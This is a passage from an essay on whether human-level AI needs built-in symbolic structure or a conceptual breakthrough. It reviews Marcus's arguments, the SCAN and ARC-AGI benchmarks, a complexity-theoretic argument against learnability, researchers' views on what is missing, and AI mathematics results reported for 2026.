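In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a small experiment based on this argument. He trained a network to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which always end in 0. Then he gave it 1111. People who see a few such examples usually guess that the rule is "copy the number" and answer 1111, but the network answered 1110.

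The training rule shows why. In a simple network, each training step changes a weight *w* by

Δ*w* = −η × δ × *x*,

where *x* is the input that the weight multiplies, δ measures how the error depends on the receiving unit's total and η sets the size of the step. In Marcus's examples, the last digit was always 0, so *x* = 0 and the weights from that digit never changed. Meanwhile the last output learned to give 0 every time. Nothing the network learned about copying the other digits carried over.

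Marcus concluded that minds need variables, which are placeholders that can stand for any item, and operations that work on whatever fills them. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues had found evidence of this ability in seven-month-old infants. The infants listened for two minutes to sequences such as "ga ti ga", in which the first and third syllables match. They then paid more attention to sequences with a different pattern, even though every syllable in the test was new to them. They had evidently learned something more abstract than particular sounds, though the experiment does not show whether they were born with a mechanism for doing so.

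The copying problem disappears if the network uses the same weight for every digit, because whatever it learns about one position then applies to all of them. Sharing weights this way is an inductive bias, an assumption built into a learning system's structure or training rule before it sees any data. Marcus's network failed because it learned each position separately. People can build in a better assumption without programming any rule for copying numbers.

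### Testing networks on new combinations

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017) introduced a larger test of the same question, called SCAN. A network reads a command such as "jump twice" and writes the actions, in this case JUMP JUMP. Thirteen words and a few rules for combining them produce 20,910 possible commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent networks then standard for translation, which read a sentence one word at a time. They trained each version five times for every experiment.

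| What the test commands required | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| Commands chosen at random from the full set | 99.8% |
| Sequences of 24 to 48 actions, after training on 22 or fewer | 20.8% |
| New uses of "turn left", after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| New uses of "jump", after training on it alone | 1.2% |

The networks were trained on commands that combined "twice" and "around" with "walk", "run" and "look", but they could not apply these words to "jump". They did much better with "turn left" because their training included left turns in many other commands. After training on eight combined commands that used "jump", their accuracy on the rest was 38.3%, and after 32 it was 88.4%. A person would not need 32 examples. The networks were learning to generalise, but gradually, rather than all at once as they would if they had learned a rule.

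*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which networks had to combine familiar words in new ways, as in "jump around right". They did considerably better but still did not learn the rules. Convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, did better than recurrent ones, but their remaining mistakes followed no sensible pattern.

Five years after SCAN was published, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a network to have the missing ability. They used a transformer, the standard network design behind chatbots, and added no symbolic machinery. They mainly changed the training tasks, each of which had a new made-up language, a few examples of how it worked and a new instruction to carry out. Because the meanings of the words changed from task to task, the network could not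 succeed by storing them in its parameters. It had to work them out from the examples and recombine them.

Lake and Baroni then gave the network and 25 people the same test. Each person studied 14 instructions in an invented language and answered 10 new ones by arranging coloured circles.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers that were longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |

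The scores match closely partly because Lake and Baroni trained the network to imitate typical human mistakes at about the rate people made them, which pushed its score toward 80%. In the best training run, the network got every answer right when it gave its most probable response, which is better evidence of what it had learned than the match. The same approach brought error rates below 1% on SCAN's tests of new words and word combinations.

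This counts against the view that ordinary networks cannot be systematic, but it does not show that they become systematic from any data, because Lake and Baroni chose tasks that demanded this skill. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* explains that training on many related tasks gives a network a strong inductive bias for new ones. People can therefore provide the bias by choosing the tasks, without building it into the network's structure. The benchmark tests also covered new words but not new sentence structures, which may need something more.

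A different method worked on longer commands. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Denny Zhou and colleagues (2022) gave an OpenAI language model 14 worked examples of how to break a command into shorter ones and translate them in order. The model then got 99.7% on SCAN's length test, against about 16% when the examples showed step-by-step reasoning without breaking down the command this way. SCAN had been online for years, so the model may have seen some of it in training, but that can't explain the gap between the two prompts. The model could follow the procedure once people had described it, but didn't reliably come up with it unaided.

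### Lists of missing ingredients

Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman (2017) set out a broader list of what networks lacked in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They wanted machines to have:

- an intuitive understanding of physics, such as the fact that objects persist and don't pass through one another
- an intuitive understanding of other people's goals and beliefs
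- the ability to build new concepts out of familiar parts
- models of what causes what, which support explanation as well as prediction
- the ability to use earlier learning to learn new things faster

One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A DeepMind network had played the game for about 924 hours, nearly 500 times as long as the professional player it was compared with, and scored less than a tenth of that player's score. Lake and colleagues thought people learn faster because they see objects and goals on the screen and build a model of how the game works. They took no position on whether the five ingredients must be innate. A network that learned them all from data would meet their requirements, so their list supports the software objection only if general learning cannot produce them.

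Marcus argued that much would have to be innate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he proposed ten things to build in, including representations of objects, operations over variables, and notions of causality and of continuous movement through space and time. He pointed out that the designers of even AlphaZero, the DeepMind program famous for teaching itself Go and chess, gave it the rules of the games and a procedure for searching through possible moves.

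This is a fair description of AlphaZero, but its search procedure is short and works for many games, while the design Marcus recommended contains much more specific knowledge. Language models have since learned to answer ordinary questions about objects, causes and other people's beliefs without any of those ten items in their code, though all ten appear throughout their training text. What they learn from text might still be too shallow for situations nobody has written about, and testing for that requires unfamiliar problems.

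### The ARC tests

AI researcher François Chollet designed such a test in 2019. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by adding enough data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring instead how efficiently a system learns something new, given its existing knowledge and experience.

His test, later named ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and involve only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. On one published set of puzzles, ordinary people averaged about 64%. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, got about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written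 grid operations.

Making language models larger was not enough to solve ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that now runs the tests, reports that the best score in the 2024 contest rose from 33% to 55.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. o3 was a reasoning model, which developers train to work through a problem at length before it answers. Models that answered directly still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. Chollet was therefore right that more training of the same kind would not be enough, at least at the scales developers had reached. But the addition that made the difference was more time to reason, which is a general method, rather than a set of built-in concepts.

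ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses harder puzzles of the same type. At least two people solved each one in two attempts or fewer, and the average test-taker got about 60%. ARC Prize put the human cost at $17 a puzzle. The 2025 contest winner scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. By late December, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that a company that had added its own reasoning procedure to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 75% on the public puzzles at under $8 each. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles. One model in that contest, trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

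ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, is closer to the Frostbite challenge. It consists of small games with no instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions. The player has to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game. The best score by a leading model was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% by July.

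ARC Prize first used the second-best human player on each level as its human baseline, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded lucky early choices. The baseline it applied to GPT-6 Astra in September is the median number of actions among people who finished the level. About 500 members of the public took part. Since the median leaves out people who gave up, it describes a somewhat better player than the average participant.

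AI scores then rose very quickly, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and controls what information it retains. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. A second harness, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
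|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. People received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. The score counts only actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering it.

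These results undermine the idea that a machine needs hand-built concepts of objects and causes to learn an unfamiliar game in a few moves. They are weaker evidence about messier situations. ARC Prize points out that the games are small and predictable and have definite goals, and it does not regard Astra as a human-level general intelligence. Astra had also been trained on an enormous amount of text before its first game, and Chollet's definition of intelligence takes such experience into account.

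### A proof that learning cannot work?

If learning a mind from data were mathematically out of reach, people would have to supply much of its structure themselves. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that it is out of reach. They imagined an engineer who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each one a situation *s* paired with something a person might do in it. From these examples she must find a program *A*, of limited size, that behaves acceptably a little more often than chance:

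Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>| / |*B*| + ε.

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*<sub>*s*</sub> is the set of acceptable ones in situation *s*, and ε is a small margin. If two out of ten behaviours are acceptable, chance is 20% and the program has to do slightly better than that.

Van Rooij and colleagues then showed that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had studied in 2022. In that problem, someone receives labelled examples and a promise that either a short program predicts every label or no program of limited size does much better than guessing. The task is to determine which is true. A fast learner would settle the question, because one could train it and check its predictions on fresh examples.

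Hirahara had proved that this problem is NP-hard under randomised reductions. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore give a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. The conclusion that learning is intractable assumes that this is impossible. Most computer scientists believe it is, but nobody has proved it, and the assumption would be false if P equalled NP.

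The proof does not need the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, takes exponential time. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, but the theorem still holds, because a method can beat exponential time and still be slower than polynomial time. For example, 2<sup>√*n*</sup> grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2<sup>*n*</sup>. If *n* is 10,000, 2<sup>√*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup> and 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>3,010</sup>. Without the hypothesis, however, NP-hardness gives much less reason to say that the learning task takes exponential time.

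The theorem's weak point is its link to human behaviour. The proof shows that a fast learner must fail on some sets of examples, such as those that encode Hirahara's hard problem. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected that the proof assumes, without justification, that human behaviour is one of those sets. He added that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for each learning system's inductive bias.

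His first objection is decisive, because the argument doesn't depend on any fact about people. If we replace the situations with pictures of handwritten digits and the behaviours with the labels 0 to 9, the same reasoning would show that nobody can train a network to read digits, yet researchers have done so for decades. Many problems that are intractable in the worst case are manageable in the cases people care about. To rule out learning a mind, someone would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and the success of language models makes that less likely.

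### Learned structure and added structure

Today's best systems clearly have some of the structure that Fodor, Marcus and Lake asked for, but people disagree about where it came from. It may have developed through general training, or developers may have added it by attaching tools, search procedures, memory and proof checkers to a network that needed them.

Marcus takes the second view. In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that both models did better when they could write and run computer code. A code interpreter manipulates symbols by explicit rules, so he counted a model that uses one as the kind of hybrid he had recommended for decades. He still argued that language models alone would not lead to general intelligence.

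The ARC-AGI-3 scores give him some support. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes Astra's near-perfect result to the test setup, and memory plainly mattered. At its lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with the provider adapter and 35.2% with the standard harness. Other developers went further and told models how to approach a game. Zeng and colleagues' harness makes a model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything it has seen so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached about 99% on the public games, by the developers' own measurement. Another system of this type, Tycho, scored 100% on the public demonstration set for $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

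Even so, the harness cannot account for most of the progress. Scores on the standard harness rose from 0.51% in March to 81.2% in December, mainly because the models got better. The memory settings alone were not enough for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes much the same change for that model, but tripling its earlier score of 13.33% on the public games gives only 40%. The provider adapter lets the model keep what it has already worked out, but contains no knowledge of games or rules for reasoning.

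Some of the structure that developers added in July also appeared in September without their help. While playing, Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. For example, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The notation uses variables and operations much as Marcus wanted, but nobody designed it for Astra. When Astra could run code, it also wrote its own tools for each game, including one that checked its predictions against what happened.

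Proof checkers have a similar history. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language that software could check. A year later, general-purpose reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard by writing ordinary mathematical prose, with no proof checker during the exam. Checkers are still very useful for verifying proofs, and developers can use them to train models, but models no longer needed them to find proofs at that level.

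Symbolic structure is also much less effective by itself. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built a solver that uses no neural network and instead searches for short programs that explain each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. It got 13.33% on the public puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which Case and Danger take as evidence that the two approaches work better together. They may well do so at low cost, but Chen scored much higher in the same year's contest, at 91.25%.

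Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept all this and still claim to be right about the mind. They could say that a trained network implements a symbol system if it keeps track of variables and combines parts according to rules. It is an open question whether that is the best description of how a transformer works. But the software objection depends on a stronger claim, that people must discover and build the right architecture before machines can be intelligent. A network that develops symbol-like methods in training is evidence against that claim, whether or not it counts as a symbol system.

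Where people did add structure, it was mostly simple and familiar. Computers had code interpreters, search procedures and stored notes long before deep learning, so a lack of these tools was not what had limited AI. The transformer is also a human invention, and its design helps because it applies the same parameters at every position in a text, but it is much more general than the structures on Marcus's list. Something important may still be missing, such as the ability to learn permanently from new experience, but the range of abilities that depend on a specially designed architecture has shrunk greatly.

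Hofstadter changed his mind about much of this. In 2022 he was still dismissive, and wrote in The Economist about nonsense questions that had fooled GPT-3, such as asking when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. In a mid-2023 podcast interview, after GPT-4 came out, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon leave humanity far behind. He had thought that deep thinking required loops, in which a system's activity feeds back on itself, and he was astonished that a network whose signals travel in only one direction could do so much. Language models do have one loop, because each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. Reasoning models use this loop heavily, writing thousands of words before they answer.

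## Is human-level AI waiting for a conceptual breakthrough?

Someone can give up the demand for a special architecture, as Hofstadter partly did, and still think that AI needs a conceptual breakthrough, meaning a new idea that nobody would get by refining or scaling up present methods. McCarthy believed that AI needed such ideas and that the computers of the late 1970s were already fast enough.

### McCarthy and Minsky on speed

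McCarthy wrote that when a computer needs a huge amount of calculation to match a person, its designers have not understood how the person does it. His example was chess, in which people break a position into parts, analyse each part and then work out how the parts interact. Deep Blue lacked this ability and made up for it with many millions of times as much calculation.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, agreed about the hardware, writing in *Smart Machines* (1996) that computers were already powerful enough to simulate minds if someone could describe the minds clearly enough to program them. But he thought many good ideas already existed and almost nobody had worked on combining them. In his view, the brain runs on hundreds or even thousands of separate mechanisms, which evolution added piecemeal. In a 2010 PBS NOVA interview, *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he called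 the search for one magic method "a disease that has spread through my profession" and recommended building 20 or 30 ways to solve different kinds of problem, plus a part that recognises the kind of problem and picks a method.

Minsky tried machine learning in the 1950s, when he built a network of about 400 vacuum tubes that simulated a rat learning its way through a maze. The network learned slowly on harder problems, and making it larger sometimes made it worse, so he turned to designing minds from the top down. Deep learning later came close to the single method he warned against, and larger networks were a main reason for its success.

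Moravec thought the neglect of hardware had done harm. In his exchange with Hanson, he said generations of students had picked up McCarthy's attitude. He called it a "giant mistake" to look for intelligence in conscious thought, because most human skill is unconscious and needs both fast hardware and terabytes of knowledge.

McCarthy's opinion about old computers is hard to test, since it concerns a program that nobody has written. For the methods that later worked, it is clearly false. Training nanochat, Karpathy's $100 chatbot, takes roughly 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, could do at most about 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> a second, so the job would have taken

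4 × 10<sup>19</sup> / (1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or about 8,000 years.

A vastly more economical method may exist, but nobody has found it in the half century since.

### Deutsch's argument from explanation

The physicist David Deutsch named the missing idea more precisely than McCarthy had. His 2012 Aeon essay *Creative Blocks* first argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, must be possible. He had proved from quantum theory in the 1980s that a universal computer can simulate any physical object, and a brain is a physical object. Yet he thought the field had made no progress towards AGI. In a 2012 article on the Oxford Martin School website, he wrote that nobody could program an AGI any better than Alan Turing could have.

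Deutsch thought people differ from all existing programs because they create new explanations. Programmers normally start from a specification. To write a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, they know what output each input should produce. Deutsch asked his readers to imagine ordering a program that explains dark matter well enough for a physics journal. Nobody could specify the right output in advance without already having the explanation.

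Deutsch also denied that a machine could get explanations by extrapolating from experience. For decades, every calendar he saw showed a year beginning with 19, but he was not surprised when the years began with 20, because he understood how calendars work. He concluded in 2012 that AI needs a philosophical theory of how minds create explanations, and that programmers cannot start without it. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) still agreed with the philosopher Karl Popper that scientific theories are bold guesses, which evidence can test but not produce.

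Deutsch's argument about specifications does not fully support his conclusion, because people can often check an answer that they could not have produced. For example, a proof checker can test a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, so developers can reward a network for each proof that passes without needing a theory of creativity. Dark matter is a better example for Deutsch, because checking an explanation of it could take years of observation. His calendar example counts against a system that only repeats the most common pattern, but a network that has learned to count would also expect 2000 after 1999.

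Readers immediately disputed Deutsch's claim of no progress. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* pointed to Bayesian networks, which calculate how evidence should change the probabilities of connected events. That autumn, a deep neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

### What researchers now think is missing

Yann LeCun, whose convolutional networks transformed image recognition, thinks language models are a dead end. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI. A world model predicts what will happen in physical surroundings, including the results of an action. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company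 has a car that can drive itself everywhere. He granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, which he attributed to the predictable sequences in those subjects.

LeCun's design does not predict every pixel of a video, because most of the detail, such as the movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable and useless. An encoder *E* condenses each scene into a short list of numbers. A predictor *P* takes the current scene *x* and an action *a* and estimates the summary of the next scene, *y*. Training reduces

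‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted summary and the actual one. An encoder that gave every scene the same summary would score a perfect zero and be useless, so the training also needs a safeguard against that. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model of this type, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. In laboratories that were new to it, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is useful progress, but V-JEPA 2 is still a neural network, and its developers trained it with backpropagation. The breakthrough LeCun wants is a different target for training, which is a far smaller departure than Deutsch had in mind.

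Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn what a person would say rather than what would happen. In his view, they have no goal in the world to measure success against, and unexpected events do not change their parameters. Sutton wants systems that keep learning from the results of their own actions for as long as they run.

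Two months later, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who becomes excellent after 10,000 hours of practice and another who does well after only 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thought today's models resemble the first student, only with much more practice. He said AI had been in an age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025 and was now back in an age of research, though with big computers. He expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

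Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, lists more gaps but expects AGI sooner. According to 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), he said in June 2026 that AI must learn to pose questions as well as answer them, and that agents need a memory that absorbs new experience without losing the old. He said that letting a model read longer texts would not give it such a memory. AI科技大本营's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026) adds that he did not expect a model to reach AGI by improving itself on text and code alone, because it would also have to understand the physical world. Yet 虎嗅网's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026) reports that Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years. His co-founder Shane Legg expected developers to close the current gaps in one to three years.

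Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain's learning methods for AI safety, expects human-level AI to be a different kind of system from language models. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argued that language models get most of their ability by imitating people. People had nobody to imitate when they first invented language, science and industry, so he thinks the brain must use a more powerful learning method that AI researchers have yet to find. He guessed that once a system using such a method does anything impressive, it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to surpass people at nearly everything.

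LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever could all cite the example of a teenager who quickly learns to drive from a little real-world experience. Researchers disagree about how much of today's technology will remain in use. Hassabis expects to build on language models, whereas Byrnes expects something else to overtake them.

### The 2025 survey

Many other researchers doubted that present methods would be enough. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% of those who answered the question chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely." Of the survey's 475 respondents, about two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students.

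Respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other physical systems. If the AGI question drew a share in that range, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of five to seven percentage points, and self-selection could add further error.

The survey's wording is a bigger problem than its sample. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the panel behind the survey saw in current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events. A respondent who expected developers to fix these by adding a memory to a language model might have counted that as a current approach or as a new one. Respondents also answered when reasoning models were new, and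 61.8% estimated that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning. The Mathematical Olympiad results of 2025 soon made that expectation look doubtful.

### Abilities that were supposed to need the idea

People who think an idea is missing have sometimes said what machines could not do without it.

| Who and when | What machines could not do | Position in December 2026 |
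|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, 2007 | Play Go well | AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 |
| McCarthy, 2007 | Learn much by reading, or understand language outside narrow subjects | Language models do both |
| Minsky, 2010 | Answer a question that depends on knowing that a string can pull but not push | Language models answer it and explain why |
| LeCun, 2022 | Learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Language models learned it, the first of them within about a year |
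| Deutsch, 2012 | Explain dark matter in a publishable paper | Dark matter is still unexplained |
| LeCun, 2026 | Learn to drive in hours, or drive anywhere | Not achieved |

Go is the most instructive of these examples because McCarthy also said what mechanism was missing. He thought a program would have to divide the board into smaller positions and analyse them separately, as people do. AlphaGo's designers gave it no such procedure. They combined a search through possible moves with neural networks that judged the whole board, and both techniques existed when McCarthy wrote. People could therefore build a champion without the mechanism he described, but its absence did make programs less reliable. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, by slowly surrounding one of its large groups of stones. KataGo failed to detect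 the danger until it was too late to save the group.

LeCun's prediction about the table was unusually bold. He said in a January 2022 podcast that no text explains such things and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn them. He later offered a more general argument, which is that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has some probability *e* of leading the answer astray. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is then

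(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens has less than one chance in 20,000 of being right.

The formula holds only if errors are independent and can't be corrected later. Reasoning models often go back and correct their mistakes. When a proof checker rejects a false step, the model can try again until it finds a valid one. Without either kind of correction, AI would have almost no chance of getting a long proof right.

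### The mathematical results of 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had tried since 1859 to prove this statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. Under LeCun's formula, even at a rate of one fatal error per million lines, the proof would have had about a one in 24 million chance of being correct.

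The Riemann result was the latest in a series of AI results in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids in September. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but denied that it shows AGI has arrived. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who guided Claude for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge. That may be true of this proof, but Anthropic reports in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm for the paper's refutation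 with no human input. People supplied the problem in every case, so these results don't settle Hassabis's doubt about whether AI can find good questions.

De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people insight, and this one does not. Alpöge published no readable version. Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a readable version would run to about 60,000 pages, most of which Alpöge suspects are unnecessary. Deutsch could make the same complaint, since a proof can show that something is true without explaining why. However, simpler proofs may follow an unreadable one. Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

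The results show that AI can make major discoveries without a philosophical theory of discovery, at least where a computer can check the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test." But much of science and ordinary work has no such test, or has one that takes years.

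### Learning from little, and learning on the job

AI still needs far more data than people do. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words, about 110,000 times as many as a child hears by the age of thirteen. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Llama learned about medicine, law and dozens of programming languages, and children also learn from what they see and touch. In the 2023 BabyLM challenge, researchers trained models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by thirteen. On the contest's tests, which mostly covered grammar and basic language understanding, the best of these models outscored some that were trained on trillions of words. So models may not need superhuman amounts of text to learn the rules of language, even if they do to gain broad knowledge.

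Driving shows a similar gap. Fifty hours of practice at 30 miles an hour gives a teenager 1,500 miles of experience. When the robotaxi company Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in 2020, its cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, over 13,000 times as many. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the teenager had already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move, and Waymo needed a much safer driver than the average teenager. But LeCun's complaint still holds, because Waymo's cars still serve only areas that the company has prepared for.

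Language models also struggle to learn on the job, because their parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. A model can use the text in its context, but it loses that information when the context is gone. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which is 83 hours of speech at 150 words a minute. That is about two working weeks, whereas an employee can build on years of experience. Developers work around this limit with notes and summaries, which can make a large difference, as GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

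Training the parameters continuously brings other problems. A network that learns a new task often forgets an old one, and it can also gradually lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured the second effect in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two new kinds, and so on through 2,000 tasks. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the same as a simple network with no hidden layers. Continually replacing a tiny fraction of the least useful units with new random ones kept the network able to learn. The experiments used small networks, so they are weak evidence of how severe the problem is in a large language model. The remedy was a modest change to backpropagation, which suggests that continual learning may not need a new theory of the mind.

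These weaknesses also don't extend to every kind of quick learning. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly within a session, although playing them did not change its parameters.

### Can anyone define a breakthrough in advance?

Reasoning models show how hard it is to say what counts as a breakthrough. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025. Its model R1-Zero wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a simple program checked which were right. Each answer then got a score

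*A* = (*r* − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*,

where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 answers out of 16 are right, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers with positive scores and less likely to write the others. On a difficult American mathematics exam, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71%, and in the process the model began to write longer reasoning and to recheck its own steps.

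This can accurately be called a breakthrough, because larger language models had not acquired the ability by predicting more text, or a refinement, because reinforcement learning was decades old and rewarding right answers is an obvious thing to try. The AAAI survey would be hard to score for the same reason, since respondents never had to say whether this method was a "current approach."

A sceptic can avoid the problem by naming a task, the methods that will fail at it and a date. LeCun came close to doing this with his example of the object on the table, and he was wrong. Sutton's view would become testable if he predicted, for instance, that by 2030 no system with fixed parameters will do a new office job for a year as well as a person who learns as they go. Without such a prediction, sceptics can call each success a refinement and say the missing idea is needed for whatever machines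 still do badly. Their opponents can also describe any new method as more of the same.

### What a missing idea implies about dates

Suppose that one idea is missing and that researchers have the same chance of finding it every year. The probability that they find it within *t* years is

*P*(*t*) = 1 − e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>,

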